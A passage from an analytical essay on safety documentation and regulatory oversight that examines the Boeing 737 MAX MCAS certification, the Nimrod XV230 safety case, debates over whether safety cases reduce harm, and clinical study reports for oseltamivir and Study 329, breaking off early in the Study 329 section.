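DO-178C leaves it to others to write sound requirements for the system as a whole. On two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, software responded to false sensor readings as its engineers had specified, and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

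The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. Boeing made it much more powerful a year before the FAA approved the aircraft, but several of the documents the FAA relied on still described the weaker version.

### A redesign and its documents

Boeing began the MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. The larger engines did not fit in the old position under the wings, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how this changed the handling at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). In a fast, tight turn, pilots pulling back on the control column felt its resistance slacken, but FAA rules require a smooth response. MCAS corrected this by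 tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

At first MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the MAX also handled poorly at lower speeds when it was close to stalling. On 30 March 2016 the programme's leaders approved a version that worked at low speed too and could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. (A control surface has to move further in slow air to have the same effect.)

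After the crashes, specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities examined the certification records and reported their findings in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The table combines these findings with those of the House committee.

| Document | Who had it | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements for the MCAS software | Boeing | Revision C covered only high speed, revision D added low speed, and the approved aircraft used revision E |
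| Coordination sheet recording design limits and assumptions | Boeing | Engineers updated it with the 2.5-degree limit |
| Analysis of single and multiple failures | Boeing | It covered revision C, and Boeing did not update it |
| System safety assessment | FAA, which later delegated its approval to Boeing | It contained no analysis of MCAS after revision C |
| Certification plans and preliminary safety assessment | FAA | Boeing did not add the low-speed function |
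| Flight crew operations manual | Airlines and pilots | Boeing removed MCAS from the draft |

Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case, so it saw no need to revise the safety assessment when it extended MCAS to low speeds. On the morning of the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 emailed an FAA official to ask that MCAS be removed from the manual, saying that it operated only far outside normal flight. The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed, and the manual changed that day. The House committee could not establish whether the pilot knew about the redesign.

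Boeing denies hiding MCAS. It told the committee that it had informed regulators of the system's wider operating range many times, and that FAA staff had watched the new version work during flight tests. The committee accepted that some communications had included this information. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the information had gone to disconnected groups within the FAA, none of which could easily see what it implied.

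After the Lion Air crash, the FAA reviewed its certification of MCAS and concluded in a draft report that Boeing had broken no rules. The review also found that an independent reviewer could not have understood the whole system from the safety assessment alone.

### Four seconds and one sensor

Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds if MCAS activated by mistake. It based this assumption on FAA guidance for test flights, which often allows one second for a pilot to recognise a fault and three more to react. The three-second figure dates back decades, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the guidance. Test pilots also know which fault is coming. When NASA researchers tested working airline pilots, the pilots took substantially longer to respond, even to events they expected.

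MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second. At that rate it would reach the original limit of 0.6 degrees in just over two seconds, before the pilot was assumed to respond. Under the new limit of 2.5 degrees, it could keep moving for about nine seconds. A pilot who responded after four seconds would have to correct about 1.1 degrees of movement, and one who took ten seconds would have to correct the full 2.5 degrees.

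In November 2012, long before the redesign, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react to a false activation in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic".

The company also assumed that pilots would fully undo each activation, and therefore that several activations would be no worse than one. But if each activation moved the stabiliser 2.5 degrees and the pilot reversed only 2, the stabiliser would be 2 degrees out of position after four activations. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times.

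A single faulty sensor set off MCAS. The MAX has two sensors that measure the angle of attack, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one per flight. Boeing's failure analysis considered what it took to be the worst case, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave false readings. Boeing had already classed that combination as catastrophic, so it did not revise the analysis when it added MCAS. But MCAS made a false reading from one sensor dangerous on its own, and this was far more likely than both sensors going wrong together. For example, if each sensor went wrong once in 100,000 flight hours, independently of the other, both would go wrong in the same hour only once in ten billion hours.

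The rules encouraged this omission. An applicant who modifies an approved aircraft must show that the changed parts, and any parts they affect, meet the applicable standards. The sensor was the same as on the previous 737 and MCAS did not affect it, so the rule did not cover it, even though the sensor affected MCAS.

A false reading could also set off the stall warning, which shakes the control column, and produce wrong airspeed and altitude figures. Boeing's analysis of false MCAS activation did not adequately consider that pilots might be dealing with these problems at the same time.

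Much of the safety assessment thus depended on the assumption about pilots. If they could easily correct a false activation, it was not dangerous enough to need a second sensor. Boeing also used the one-in-1,000 chance of being in certain flight conditions to help meet a target of one failure in ten million, which meant the system itself could fail as often as once in 10,000. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought the one-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests, not for this calculation.

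### What Boeing knew and what nobody had worked out

Boeing employees knew some of these facts but did not tell the FAA. The slow simulator response appeared in the internal coordination sheet, which the company updated six times between 2015 and 2018. In December 2015, a Boeing engineer authorised to act for the FAA asked colleagues whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS, but did not pass the concern on to the agency. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, no specific rule required Boeing to share either piece of information.

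In 2013 a group of Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function would mean more certification work and pilot training. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. The employees agreed to use the name MCAS internally but to describe it to outsiders as an addition to the existing speed trim system, which was technically true. The committee could not tell whether Boeing's later silence was deliberate deception or poor judgement.

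The FAA received other information in scattered pieces. Many of the MAX documents were revisions of those for the previous 737, so the description of MCAS was spread among several of them. A summary of the hazard analysis reached the FAA too late to influence the design, and important assumptions behind the analysis remained in Boeing's coordination sheets. FAA staff and Boeing worked through 88 issue papers on difficult questions about the aircraft, none specifically about MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA specialists would probably have demanded one on MCAS if they had fully understood the system.

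These facts do not fit neatly into the four gaps. Much of the information was written down, but no outside reviewer had enough of it in one place to know what to ask.

Boeing's staff did not fully understand MCAS either. In June 2016, when an engineer asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. The project's chief engineer approved MCAS without knowing that it used only one sensor or could activate repeatedly. Another engineer recognised that a pilot countering MCAS might end up with the stabiliser far out of position, but did not consider this a safety problem.

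This gap arose because the builders had not yet learned something. It is much less excusable than the gap in the Fogbank case, because Boeing's engineers had asked the right questions and had a simulator they could have used to investigate them. A rule requiring a new analysis after each major change could have made them investigate.

Some of the missing knowledge may have been hard to put into words. Boeing relied heavily on its chief pilot and test pilots to judge how changes would work together across the aircraft, and outside reviewers couldn't see how the records captured that judgement. A group of engineers and pilots used their collective expertise to decide that crews could handle repeated activations. But skilled test pilots are a poor guide to how an ordinary crew will cope with a surprise. The FAA needed evidence about ordinary crews more than a fuller account of the test pilots'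 skill.

### Company employees acting for the FAA

US law allows the FAA to delegate parts of certification to qualified people outside the agency. At Boeing, these people work in a special unit. Boeing employs them, but they act for the FAA when they examine designs and make findings of compliance, which are formal decisions that a design meets a particular rule. In 2019 the unit had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers.

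By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans. It had kept the right to approve two safety assessments that covered MCAS, but it delegated approval of one in December 2016 and of the other in January 2017, after rejecting a draft that needed corrections. It certified the aircraft in March 2017.

The best argument for delegation is that the company's engineers know the design. One of them asked about the single sensor 15 months before certification, a question the FAA had too little information to raise. The FAA would also need far more specialists to do all the work itself. It had only two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, and some of them were new. Most aviation authorities delegate some of their work, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that extensive delegation does not by itself make aircraft less safe if the regulator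 supervises it properly.

But an employee's knowledge of a problem helps the regulator only if the employee reports it. Boeing's procedures required unit members to try to resolve problems inside the unit before involving FAA experts. Members could contact the FAA directly about some technical questions, but then had to summarize the conversation for the unit. The reviewers also found signs that unit members faced undue pressure. Boeing later reached a $1.21 million settlement with the FAA over two cases that included allegations of such pressure, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

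*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a 2021 report by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, similarly found that the structure of Boeing's unit did not ensure that its members were independent enough. It also found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

Giving the work back to the FAA would not remove commercial pressure. At least 18 FAA officials, including 13 technical experts, thought the MAX's design did not comply with the rules because fragments from an exploding engine could cut the cable that moves the rudder, but the agency's managers approved it. In February 2019 the FAA's Boeing office rejected the company's plan to remove copper foil that protected the 787's wings from lightning. Boeing had already built about 40 sets of wings without the foil, and FAA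 managers reversed the decision a week later.

These cases are evidence that a knowledgeable outsider with access to the facts is not enough, even though managers are entitled to overrule their experts and the experts are sometimes wrong. At Millstone, too, people who found problems could not make managers fix them.

### Downer's argument

The sociologist John Downer thinks regulators can't avoid relying on builders. In *Trust and Technology* (2010) he argued that the FAA lacks the tacit knowledge to judge a complex aircraft for itself. It therefore leaves many technical questions to the company's engineers and judges whether it can trust them.

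Some of the difficulty comes from the reliability that regulators demand. Downer (2017) points out in *The Aviation Paradox* that testing one system for a billion hours would take more than 114,000 years. Engineers try to avoid this by testing single parts and calculating how rarely duplicates would fail together, as in the example of the two sensors. But duplicates may not fail independently. Birds fly in flocks, for example, so a bird strike on one engine makes a strike on the other more likely.

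Tests have a related weakness, because they can reproduce only the conditions engineers think matter. The FAA tests engines by firing dead birds into them, and specialists still argue about which birds to use, how many, and at what speed. Downer concludes that tests and calculations could never justify the FAA's confidence in a truly new airliner.

Yet airliners have generally proved about as reliable as the FAA predicted. Downer argues that this is because new models closely resemble old ones, which have flown for millions of hours. Regulators check that the changes are small and assume that the new model will perform much like its predecessor. Investigators also study each accident, and designers use what they learn. Investigators found, for example, that two Comet airliners broke up in the 1950s because their rectangular windows had weakened the metal at the corners, a weakness that pressure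 tests had failed to reveal.

Concorde, Downer's main example of a radically new airliner, had one fatal accident in about 50,000 flights. In the late 2010s, the world's airlines had about one fatal crash in every 2.5 to 3 million flights. At that rate, an aircraft making 50,000 flights would have about a 2% chance of a fatal crash. Concorde's record fits Downer's argument, but a single accident is little evidence, and flying was more dangerous in Concorde's time.

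Downer cites critics of this kind of scepticism who reply that engineers only need things to work, and that most things do. He agrees about ordinary machines, but says that very small doubts matter when a system must not fail more than once in a billion hours. Slayton and Spinardi challenge him on how stable aircraft design is, having found that many aviation engineers regarded the move to composite materials as a radical change. Downer answers that the engineers' view shows how cautious the industry is about innovation. His answer makes the theory harder to test, since almost any successful change could count as a small one.

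The MAX is a difficult case for Downer. It was the twelfth model derived from an aircraft that the FAA first approved in 1967, and few designs have had a longer record. He allows that small differences can be disastrous. But similarity to the older 737 also gave Boeing a reason to reuse old analyses and the FAA a reason to look less closely. The sensors had a long service record too, with at least 216 reports since 2004 of one failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment. Reviewers could take that record as a warning only if they knew that MCAS now depended on a single sensor.

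MCAS also suggests that Downer's argument applies less widely than it first appears to. He gives good reasons to doubt that an outsider can prove an airliner almost perfectly reliable, but finding the flaw in MCAS did not require a billion hours of testing. A reviewer with an accurate diagram could have asked, as Boeing's engineer did, what would happen if the sensor was wrong. And a regulator that relies on trusting a company's engineers has to know whether the company is pressuring them, which may be as hard to find out as a technical fault.

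### Reform since 2020

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Companies must now tell the FAA about any system that can move an airliner's controls without a crew command, and how that system can fail. The FAA must check the assumptions about human behaviour behind a new critical feature before it delegates the relevant findings. It also approves the people who join company units. Companies may not stop these people from talking to the agency, and the Act allows larger fines for putting undue pressure on them.

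These rules address several of the failures at Boeing. Under them, the company would have had to explain MCAS as a system in its own right, and the FAA would have had to examine the four-second assumption. The Act can do less about a question an engineer asks and then drops, because the FAA may never learn that anyone asked it.

The FAA then issued a rule on system safety assessments in August 2024. An advisory group had recommended such changes in 2001, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review complained that the delay let companies use "geriatric guidance". The rule sets common standards for assessing an airliner's systems, including its flight controls. It requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, with special emphasis on hidden faults that become dangerous only when something else fails.

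This rule would have prevented Boeing from relying on a single sensor for MCAS if the company had classed a false activation as catastrophic. But Boeing gave it a lower rating, partly because it expected pilots to respond quickly. Reviewers therefore have to question the rating as well as check that the design meets the rule for that rating.

Delegation remains central to the American system in 2026. The FAA renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years in 2025, and that autumn it again let the company issue safety certificates for some newly built MAX and 787 aircraft. The Department of Transportation OIG still lists two of its 14 recommendations from 2021 as open. One asks the FAA to update the rule on changed aircraft, which did not require Boeing to reconsider the unchanged sensor.

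## The Nimrod safety case

The FAA never had one complete and current account of MCAS. Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD) was better informed about its Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft. It had commissioned a safety case, which listed the fire hazard that destroyed one of the aircraft about 18 months later.

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people aboard died. A Royal Air Force (RAF) board of inquiry identified the probable physical causes, and the government then asked Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, to investigate the wider causes. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), blamed the MOD and two companies, BAE Systems and QinetiQ, and criticised ten people in those organisations.

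### Fuel and a hot duct

Haddon-Cave traced the fire to three design decisions. In about 1969 the manufacturer, Hawker Siddeley, ran a duct carrying hot air from the engines through a "dry bay", a compartment beside a fuel tank that should contain no loose fuel. In about 1979 British Aerospace added a cooling pack that used the same hot air. In about 1989 it fitted permanent equipment for refuelling in flight. The first two changes put pipes in the bay that could reach about 400°C, hot enough to ignite jet fuel without a spark, and the third created a new way for fuel to get there.

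The fuel most likely came from an overflow during refuelling, although a leaking pipe coupling was also possible. JPT's *Risk management* describes how the fuel ran back along the aircraft, collected in the bay and touched the exposed duct. The crew received the first warnings 11 minutes after refuelling, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, and the cabin lost pressure within a minute. The crew could not reach the bay, which had no fire suppression system. After about five minutes the heat boiled the fuel in the tank, the tank ruptured, and the aircraft broke up.

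### Hazard H73

BAE Systems, the successor to the original manufacturers, began the safety case in April 2001, when Nimrods had been flying for over 30 years. It did the first two phases, and the MOD's Nimrod project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard from the hot duct, number H73, was in both groups. For many of the open hazards, the company had only vaguely recommended "further work". At handover meetings in 2004, it deliberately did not tell the MOD how many hazards it had left in this state, and gave the impression that it had finished the job. In response to the review, BAE Systems apologised and accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its procedures.

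The MOD and QinetiQ could have found the gaps by reading the reports. But the MOD team had put a relatively junior person in charge and did not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint presentation.

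The MOD team then had to decide how serious the outstanding hazards were, and it classed H73 as "Tolerable". The team's leader, Air Commodore George Baber, later told the inquest that the team had made a mistake in assessing the hazard, according to a BBC report copied to an online aviation forum. He said that nobody would have passed the Nimrod as safe to fly if they had known then what they knew now.

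In November 2004, a few months before the team finished, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". But Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* explains that the MOD tended to treat such incidents as one-offs. Nobody considered what the rupture meant for the safety case.

### Writing to confirm that an aircraft is safe

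Haddon-Cave found that most of the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, which made the safety case seem like paperwork.

A long record without a fire is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Suppose a fleet flies 10,000 hours a year for 30 years, 300,000 hours in total, without a certain kind of fire. If such fires happened once every 100,000 hours on average, the fleet would still have about a 5% chance of having none in that time. The record therefore can't confidently rule out an average of one fire every ten years. It is also weaker evidence if the aircraft or its use has changed. The Nimrod spent its first two decades without permanent refuelling equipment, and the RAF flew its ageing fleet much more intensively from the late 1990s, over Kosovo, Iraq and Afghanistan.

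People who already believed the Nimrod was safe could easily support that conclusion by collecting old design documents, a practice Haddon-Cave called "archaeology". If a document from 1969 showed that the duct met its specification, an author could file it as evidence of safety. Collecting such documents would not prompt the author to ask how refuelling equipment fitted 20 years later might affect the same bay.

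Reviewers could then check that the work had gone through the right stages without examining the argument. ONR, the British nuclear regulator, notes in *LC14 Safety Documentation* (2019) that the MOD appeared to have a robust process, including independent assessment. A former railway inspector had described the same problem to Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash, saying that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

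The assumption that the aircraft was safe explains only part of what happened. BAE Systems' managers knew they had left hazards open and concealed this by saying nothing. The MOD was also trying to cut its logistics costs by 20% in five years, and people with too little time may skip a report whatever they believe about the aircraft.

### What the maintainers and designers knew

The file contained nearly all the essential knowledge. It listed hazard H73, and anyone with drawings of the bay could see that it had a hot duct close to fuel and no means of putting out a fire. A competent reader needed no special skill in building Nimrods to ask what would happen if the fuel leaked.

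The aircraft's users could have added facts about how often it actually leaked. None of the air or ground crews at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's home base, had helped to write the safety case, and very few knew that it existed. But they might not have raised the alarm. Haddon-Cave found that fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had come to seem normal, and FlightGlobal reports that the board of inquiry found the MOD had failed to fully recognise the risk for around two decades. An outsider might have been more alarmed by the crews' experience than they were.

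The designers' knowledge is harder to trace. BAE Systems had inherited the records of the companies that made all three changes, but most of the engineers from 1969 had presumably retired by 2001. Haddon-Cave concluded that proper skill and care would have revealed the fire risks from both the duct and the refuelling equipment. Even authors who overlooked the overflow could have dealt with H73, because a coupling could also have leaked fuel onto the duct.

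Haddon-Cave wanted the MOD to keep safety cases but write them itself, with a major role for the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. This supports the view that those closest to a system should do the safety work. But the MOD's own team made the final error over H73, so moving the work in-house would not have been enough. Haddon-Cave also recommended an independent regulator, and the MOD created the Military Aviation Authority in 2010.

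### Leveson's criticism

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, cited the Nimrod in a 2011 paper arguing that US regulators should not adopt safety cases. She summarised her reasons in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a discussion on an engineers' mailing list. The first was confirmation bias, since someone asked to argue that a system is safe will tend to find reasons why it is. She wrote that reviewers have the same bias. She also thought regulators would need an impractical amount of expertise to judge a different argument for every system.

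Leveson preferred prescriptive rules based on past experience. She argued that a company that must follow a set process cannot choose what to tell the regulator or leave out negative evidence.

Another member of the list replied that any regulatory system is open to confirmation bias if the developer supplies the evidence, because developers can select their facts. The 737 MAX case supports this reply. Boeing worked under detailed rules but still chose which combination of sensor failures to analyse and how quickly to assume pilots would react. Prescriptive rules reduce the number of such choices, but only where regulators have learned from earlier accidents what to prescribe.

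Peter Wilkinson, who helped regulate British offshore platforms in the 1990s, responded to Leveson's paper in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He accepted her point about bias and said it was why British and Australian offshore regulators challenge safety cases so rigorously. He thought she had relied too much on the Nimrod example and paid too little attention to the regulator's role. Their positions are fairly close, because Leveson doubted that American regulators could provide enough expert challenge, while Wilkinson thought that British and Australian regulators, who seemed to have higher status and pay, already did.

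BAE Systems' concealment of known hazards in the Nimrod worked only because two other organisations did not read the reports, and neither had to be dishonest to leave them unread. Rushby is therefore too generous to the safety-case method when he treats the Nimrod as malpractice, essentially a failure of disclosure, and sets it aside in discussing how to evaluate honest safety cases.

### Arguing against the claim

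One remedy for bias is to give authors a different task. Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "Risk Cases" so that people would think about managing risk rather than assume safety. John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York similarly advised authors to argue that "the risks are controlled" and to say where the system still needs work. An author could then report an open hazard without undermining the document's conclusion.

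Another is to search for defeaters, the reasons for doubting a step in an argument. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds, and later writers added a third. Suppose a safety case claimed that fire in the Nimrod's dry bay was improbable because no such fire had occurred in 30 years:

| Kind of defeater | What it attacks | Example for the dry bay |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Fuel can overflow during refuelling and run into the bay |
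| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | The aircraft refuelled in flight much less in its early years |
| Undermining | The evidence | Crews may not have reported every small fire or leak |

Goodenough and colleagues, whose work Rushby reviews, proposed measuring confidence in an argument by the share of defeaters, or objections, that it survives. If reviewers raise ten and the authors answer eight, the score is 0.8. Rushby objects that authors can inflate the score. Adding ten weak objections and answering them all would raise it to 18 out of 20, or 0.9, without making anything safer. Even so crude a count would have exposed the weakness of the Nimrod safety case, which left 40% of its hazards open.

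Rushby also doubts that defeaters should replace the positive argument. Reviewers need an account of how a system is supposed to stay safe before they can ask good questions about it, and no one can know that a list of doubts is complete. He would keep the argument, challenge it with defeaters, and record every challenge and answer. Later readers could then see whether anyone had seriously tested the argument, which they can't tell from a signature.

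Independent challengers are the third common remedy. Rushby notes that motivated outsiders are good at criticising other people's arguments. QinetiQ was an outsider, but it had not settled its role, and it sent someone poorly briefed to the critical meeting. ONR now expects independent reviewers of nuclear safety cases to have suitable qualifications and experience, and to examine how the authors worked as well as what they wrote. It also warns that tight deadlines and incentive schemes can weaken both the authors' work and the review.

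Kelly thought safety work often lacked people with the skill to challenge assumptions. Even with such people, some bias probably remains. Hobbs cites research showing that an unbiased safety case is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce.

### Whether safety cases reduce harm

The Nimrod's safety case failed, but one failure is weak evidence of how well safety cases work in general. Leveson wrote that offshore oil and some other industries that used safety cases had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replied that she gave no source and that British North Sea data did not support her claim.

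The British figures are not strong evidence for safety cases either. Reportable offshore accidents fell steeply after Britain adopted safety cases for the industry, but there was no comparison group, and the Piper Alpha disaster itself gave companies a powerful reason to improve. Wilkinson also warned that ordinary injury figures are a poor guide to the risk of a major disaster.

He drew instead on a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that Britain's offshore rules had improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before writing a safety case. Views on whether the rules improved safety culture were mixed, and some companies questioned whether the benefits justified the cost. The review covered perceived benefits and disadvantages, so it could not show how many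 accidents the rules had prevented.

Research since 2020 has not settled whether safety cases are effective. In *Safety Cases* (2021), Habli, Hawkins and Alexander wrote that their effectiveness and value for money remained an open question, as they do for most safety activities. They noted that supporters had relied on theory and plausible common-sense arguments, and they considered confirmation bias a credible objection. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) still draws on Haddon-Cave and Leveson for its account of what goes wrong. The practitioner interviews of 2024 and the DeepMind review of 2026 examined people's confidence and the quality of arguments, so they can't show whether safety cases prevent accidents.

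Better data would be hard to obtain because disasters are rare. Suppose a country has 100 offshore platforms, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of a disaster each year. It should expect two disasters in 20 years, or one if safety cases halve the risk. The chance of exactly one disaster is about 27% without safety cases and 37% with them, so a country that had one would learn almost nothing about whether its safety cases worked.

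## Clinical study reports: oseltamivir and Study 329

Disasters are too rare to show whether safety cases work, but the information that goes missing from drug trials is easier to count. A trial usually produces several accounts of the same events. Investigators, the doctors who run the trial at each hospital, fill in a case report form for each patient. The company uses these forms to write a clinical study report (CSR), its full account of the trial for regulators. Most other doctors see only a short article in a medical journal. Anyone who obtains the forms, the CSR and the article can count what was left out at each step.

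### What the ICH E3 guideline requires

Most CSRs follow the E3 guideline, *Structure and Content of Clinical Study Reports*, which regulators and drug companies agreed on in 1995 through the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH). It asks for "a clear explanation of how the critical design features of the study were chosen", so companies should give reasons for the comparison group, the doses and the kinds of patient they excluded. If they used an unusual measurement, the guideline suggests that it may help to describe the alternatives they rejected. This is a weaker request for design rationale than British nuclear inspectors make.

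The company should attach the protocol, the plan it wrote before the trial began. If it departed from the plan, it should state when and why, who made the decision, and which results they could see at the time. A company that already knows the results can pick whichever analysis makes its drug look best. An outsider with the protocol can check for this without knowing much about the drug.

An adverse event is any medical problem that arises during a trial, whether or not the drug caused it. For each one, the CSR should give the investigator's original words and the standard term under which the company grouped it. It should identify who judged how severe the event was and whether the drug caused it. Companies attach completed case report forms for patients who died, had another serious adverse event or left the trial because of one. They should supply enough individual data for a regulator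 to repeat the critical analyses, but only American regulators ask for listings of every patient's data.

A CSR describes an experiment and contains very little about how the company devised or made the drug. Under the guideline, a CSR needs to describe the product only briefly, giving its formulation, strength and batch numbers, so it can be complete without explaining how chemists found the molecule. The reasons for choosing a formulation and a manufacturing process go in the separate "quality" part of the application. ICH was revising the format of that part in January 2026, according to RQA (2026), an association for research quality professionals.

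A clinical study report is easier to get right than a reactor's safety report because its subject is narrower. A trial consists largely of planned and recorded events, so less of what matters is in people's heads. Some judgement still goes unrecorded. For example, a psychiatrist who hears a 14-year-old say she wishes she were dead must decide how much she means it, and the form may contain only the decision.

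### How much the public versions leave out

For years, hardly anyone outside companies and regulators had read a clinical study report (CSR). In 2013, two researchers who had worked on a review of flu drugs described 78 of them, covering 90 trials of 14 products. They had obtained 144,610 pages, with a median of 644 per report. The table gives median lengths for the parts they could measure.

| Part of the CSR | Median pages |
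|---|---|
| Synopsis | 5 |
| Discussion of whether the drug worked | 13.5 |
| Discussion of safety | 17 |
| Protocol | 62 |
| Safety data for individual patients | 109.5 |
| Attached tables | 337 |
| Effectiveness data for individual patients | 447 |

The researchers thought the synopsis closely resembled a journal article. Most of the remaining pages contain the material a reader would need to check it. For one trial of the antipsychotic aripiprazole, the protocol in the CSR had 53,713 words, about 30 times as many as the 1,763 in the journal article's methods section.

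Length is a crude measure, since a protocol contains plenty that few readers need. The researchers also used whatever CSRs they could get from public websites, freedom of information requests and the companies themselves. Nobody knows how many CSRs exist, so nobody can say whether these were typical. Most were also incomplete. The researchers could read the protocol for only 40 of the 78, and completed case report forms for only one.

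IQWiG, Germany's main agency for assessing medical treatments, measured the loss more directly in 101 trials for which it had a full CSR. It listed 1,080 outcomes that matter to patients, such as deaths, symptoms and side effects. The CSRs gave complete information on 86% of these outcomes, compared with 39% for journal articles and public trial registries combined. Fifteen of the trials had no public report. CSRs written after 1995, the year of E3, consistently covered more than 90% of the outcomes. This fits the idea that a filing rule works well once people know what to ask for, though companies may have improved their reports for other reasons.

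Companies supplied these CSRs voluntarily, and IQWiG did not receive a full one for 62% of the trials in its assessments. The companies that refused may have had worse reports or worse results. The study also measured only whether the numbers were present, not whether they were right or how often they would have changed anyone's mind. The oseltamivir and Study 329 cases give a better idea of both.

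### Oseltamivir

Governments stockpiled the flu drug oseltamivir, which Roche sells as Tamiflu, in case of a pandemic. They hoped it would prevent pneumonia and keep people out of hospital as well as shorten the illness. In 2006, reviewers from Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, concluded that it reduced complications. Three years later a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, pointed out that this conclusion depended on one article pooling ten company trials, only two of which had been published in full in journals.

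Hayashi had no access to the company, but he could tell that data were missing by following a reference. The Cochrane reviewers then asked Roche for the data, but declined to sign the confidentiality agreement it wanted. Roche later sent them extracts from the CSRs. In late 2009 the reviewers withdrew their finding on complications because they could not verify it.

They made more progress with the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the European Union and decided in November 2010 to release such documents on request. But the EMA let companies leave out some appendices, including case report forms, as long as they could supply them within 48 hours if asked. Roche refused to give the reviewers the appendices that the EMA did not hold, and the EMA declined to request them for the reviewers. The EMA's right to see the appendices therefore did not help outside reviewers,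 because the EMA had not exercised that right.

The CSRs, though incomplete, included serious adverse events that investigators had judged possibly related to oseltamivir. Neither of the two best-known journal articles on the drug had reported a related serious adverse event. In the CSRs, the reviewers also found a problem with how the trials determined who had flu. Investigators enrolled people with flu-like symptoms, laboratories later tested many of them for a rise in antibodies, and the main analyses covered only patients with confirmed flu. Although patients had been randomly assigned to oseltamivir or placebo, fewer of those on oseltamivir had confirmed flu.

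If oseltamivir weakens the antibody response, some treated patients who had flu would test negative because of the drug. The patients counted as infected would then differ between the two groups, and a difference in their results might not be due to the drug's effect on flu. The company assumed in its analysis that the test identified the same kind of patient in both groups. Reviewers could question this assumption only because the CSRs also gave results for everyone enrolled.

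In April 2013, after a long public campaign, Roche agreed to release its full CSRs. The next year the Cochrane reviewers published a new analysis of 20 oseltamivir trials. In adults the drug shortened symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3, and caused more nausea and vomiting. The reviewers found no good evidence that it reduced hospital admissions. Patients on the drug had fewer reported cases of pneumonia, but doctors had not confirmed most of them, and the benefit was not statistically significant in the trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form. A reader needs the blank forms to notice this difference in the forms, and E3 requires companies to attach a sample.

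Roche rejected the reviewers' methods. In 2015 Joanna Dobson and colleagues published a different analysis in The Lancet, using individual patients' data from nine trials. A group that Roche had funded paid for the work. Across everyone enrolled, they found that the drug shortened symptoms by about 18 hours, almost the same as the Cochrane figure. Among patients with confirmed flu, they found that it shortened symptoms by 25 hours, and that those who took it had fewer complications that needed antibiotics and fewer hospital admissions (0.6% of patients against 1.7%). A larger pooled analysis in 2023 found no clear reduction in hospital admissions, even among patients with confirmed flu.

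The two sides therefore agreed on the main benefit and disagreed mostly about which patients to count. A doctor who prescribes without a test needs the result for everyone with symptoms, while one who tests first has more reason to use the figures for confirmed flu, if the antibody problem hasn't distorted them. The CSRs let outsiders see what the disagreement was about, which the journal articles had not, though they did not settle it.

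### Study 329

In the 1990s, SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), tested the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) in Study 329, a trial of 275 adolescents with major depression. The participants took paroxetine, the older antidepressant imipramine, or a placebo for eight weeks. In 2001, the psychiatrist Martin Keller and colleagues reported in a journal article that paroxetine was safe and effective for adolescents. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, a ghostwriter at a medical communications company drafted the article from a summary of the CSR, with limited input from the named authors.

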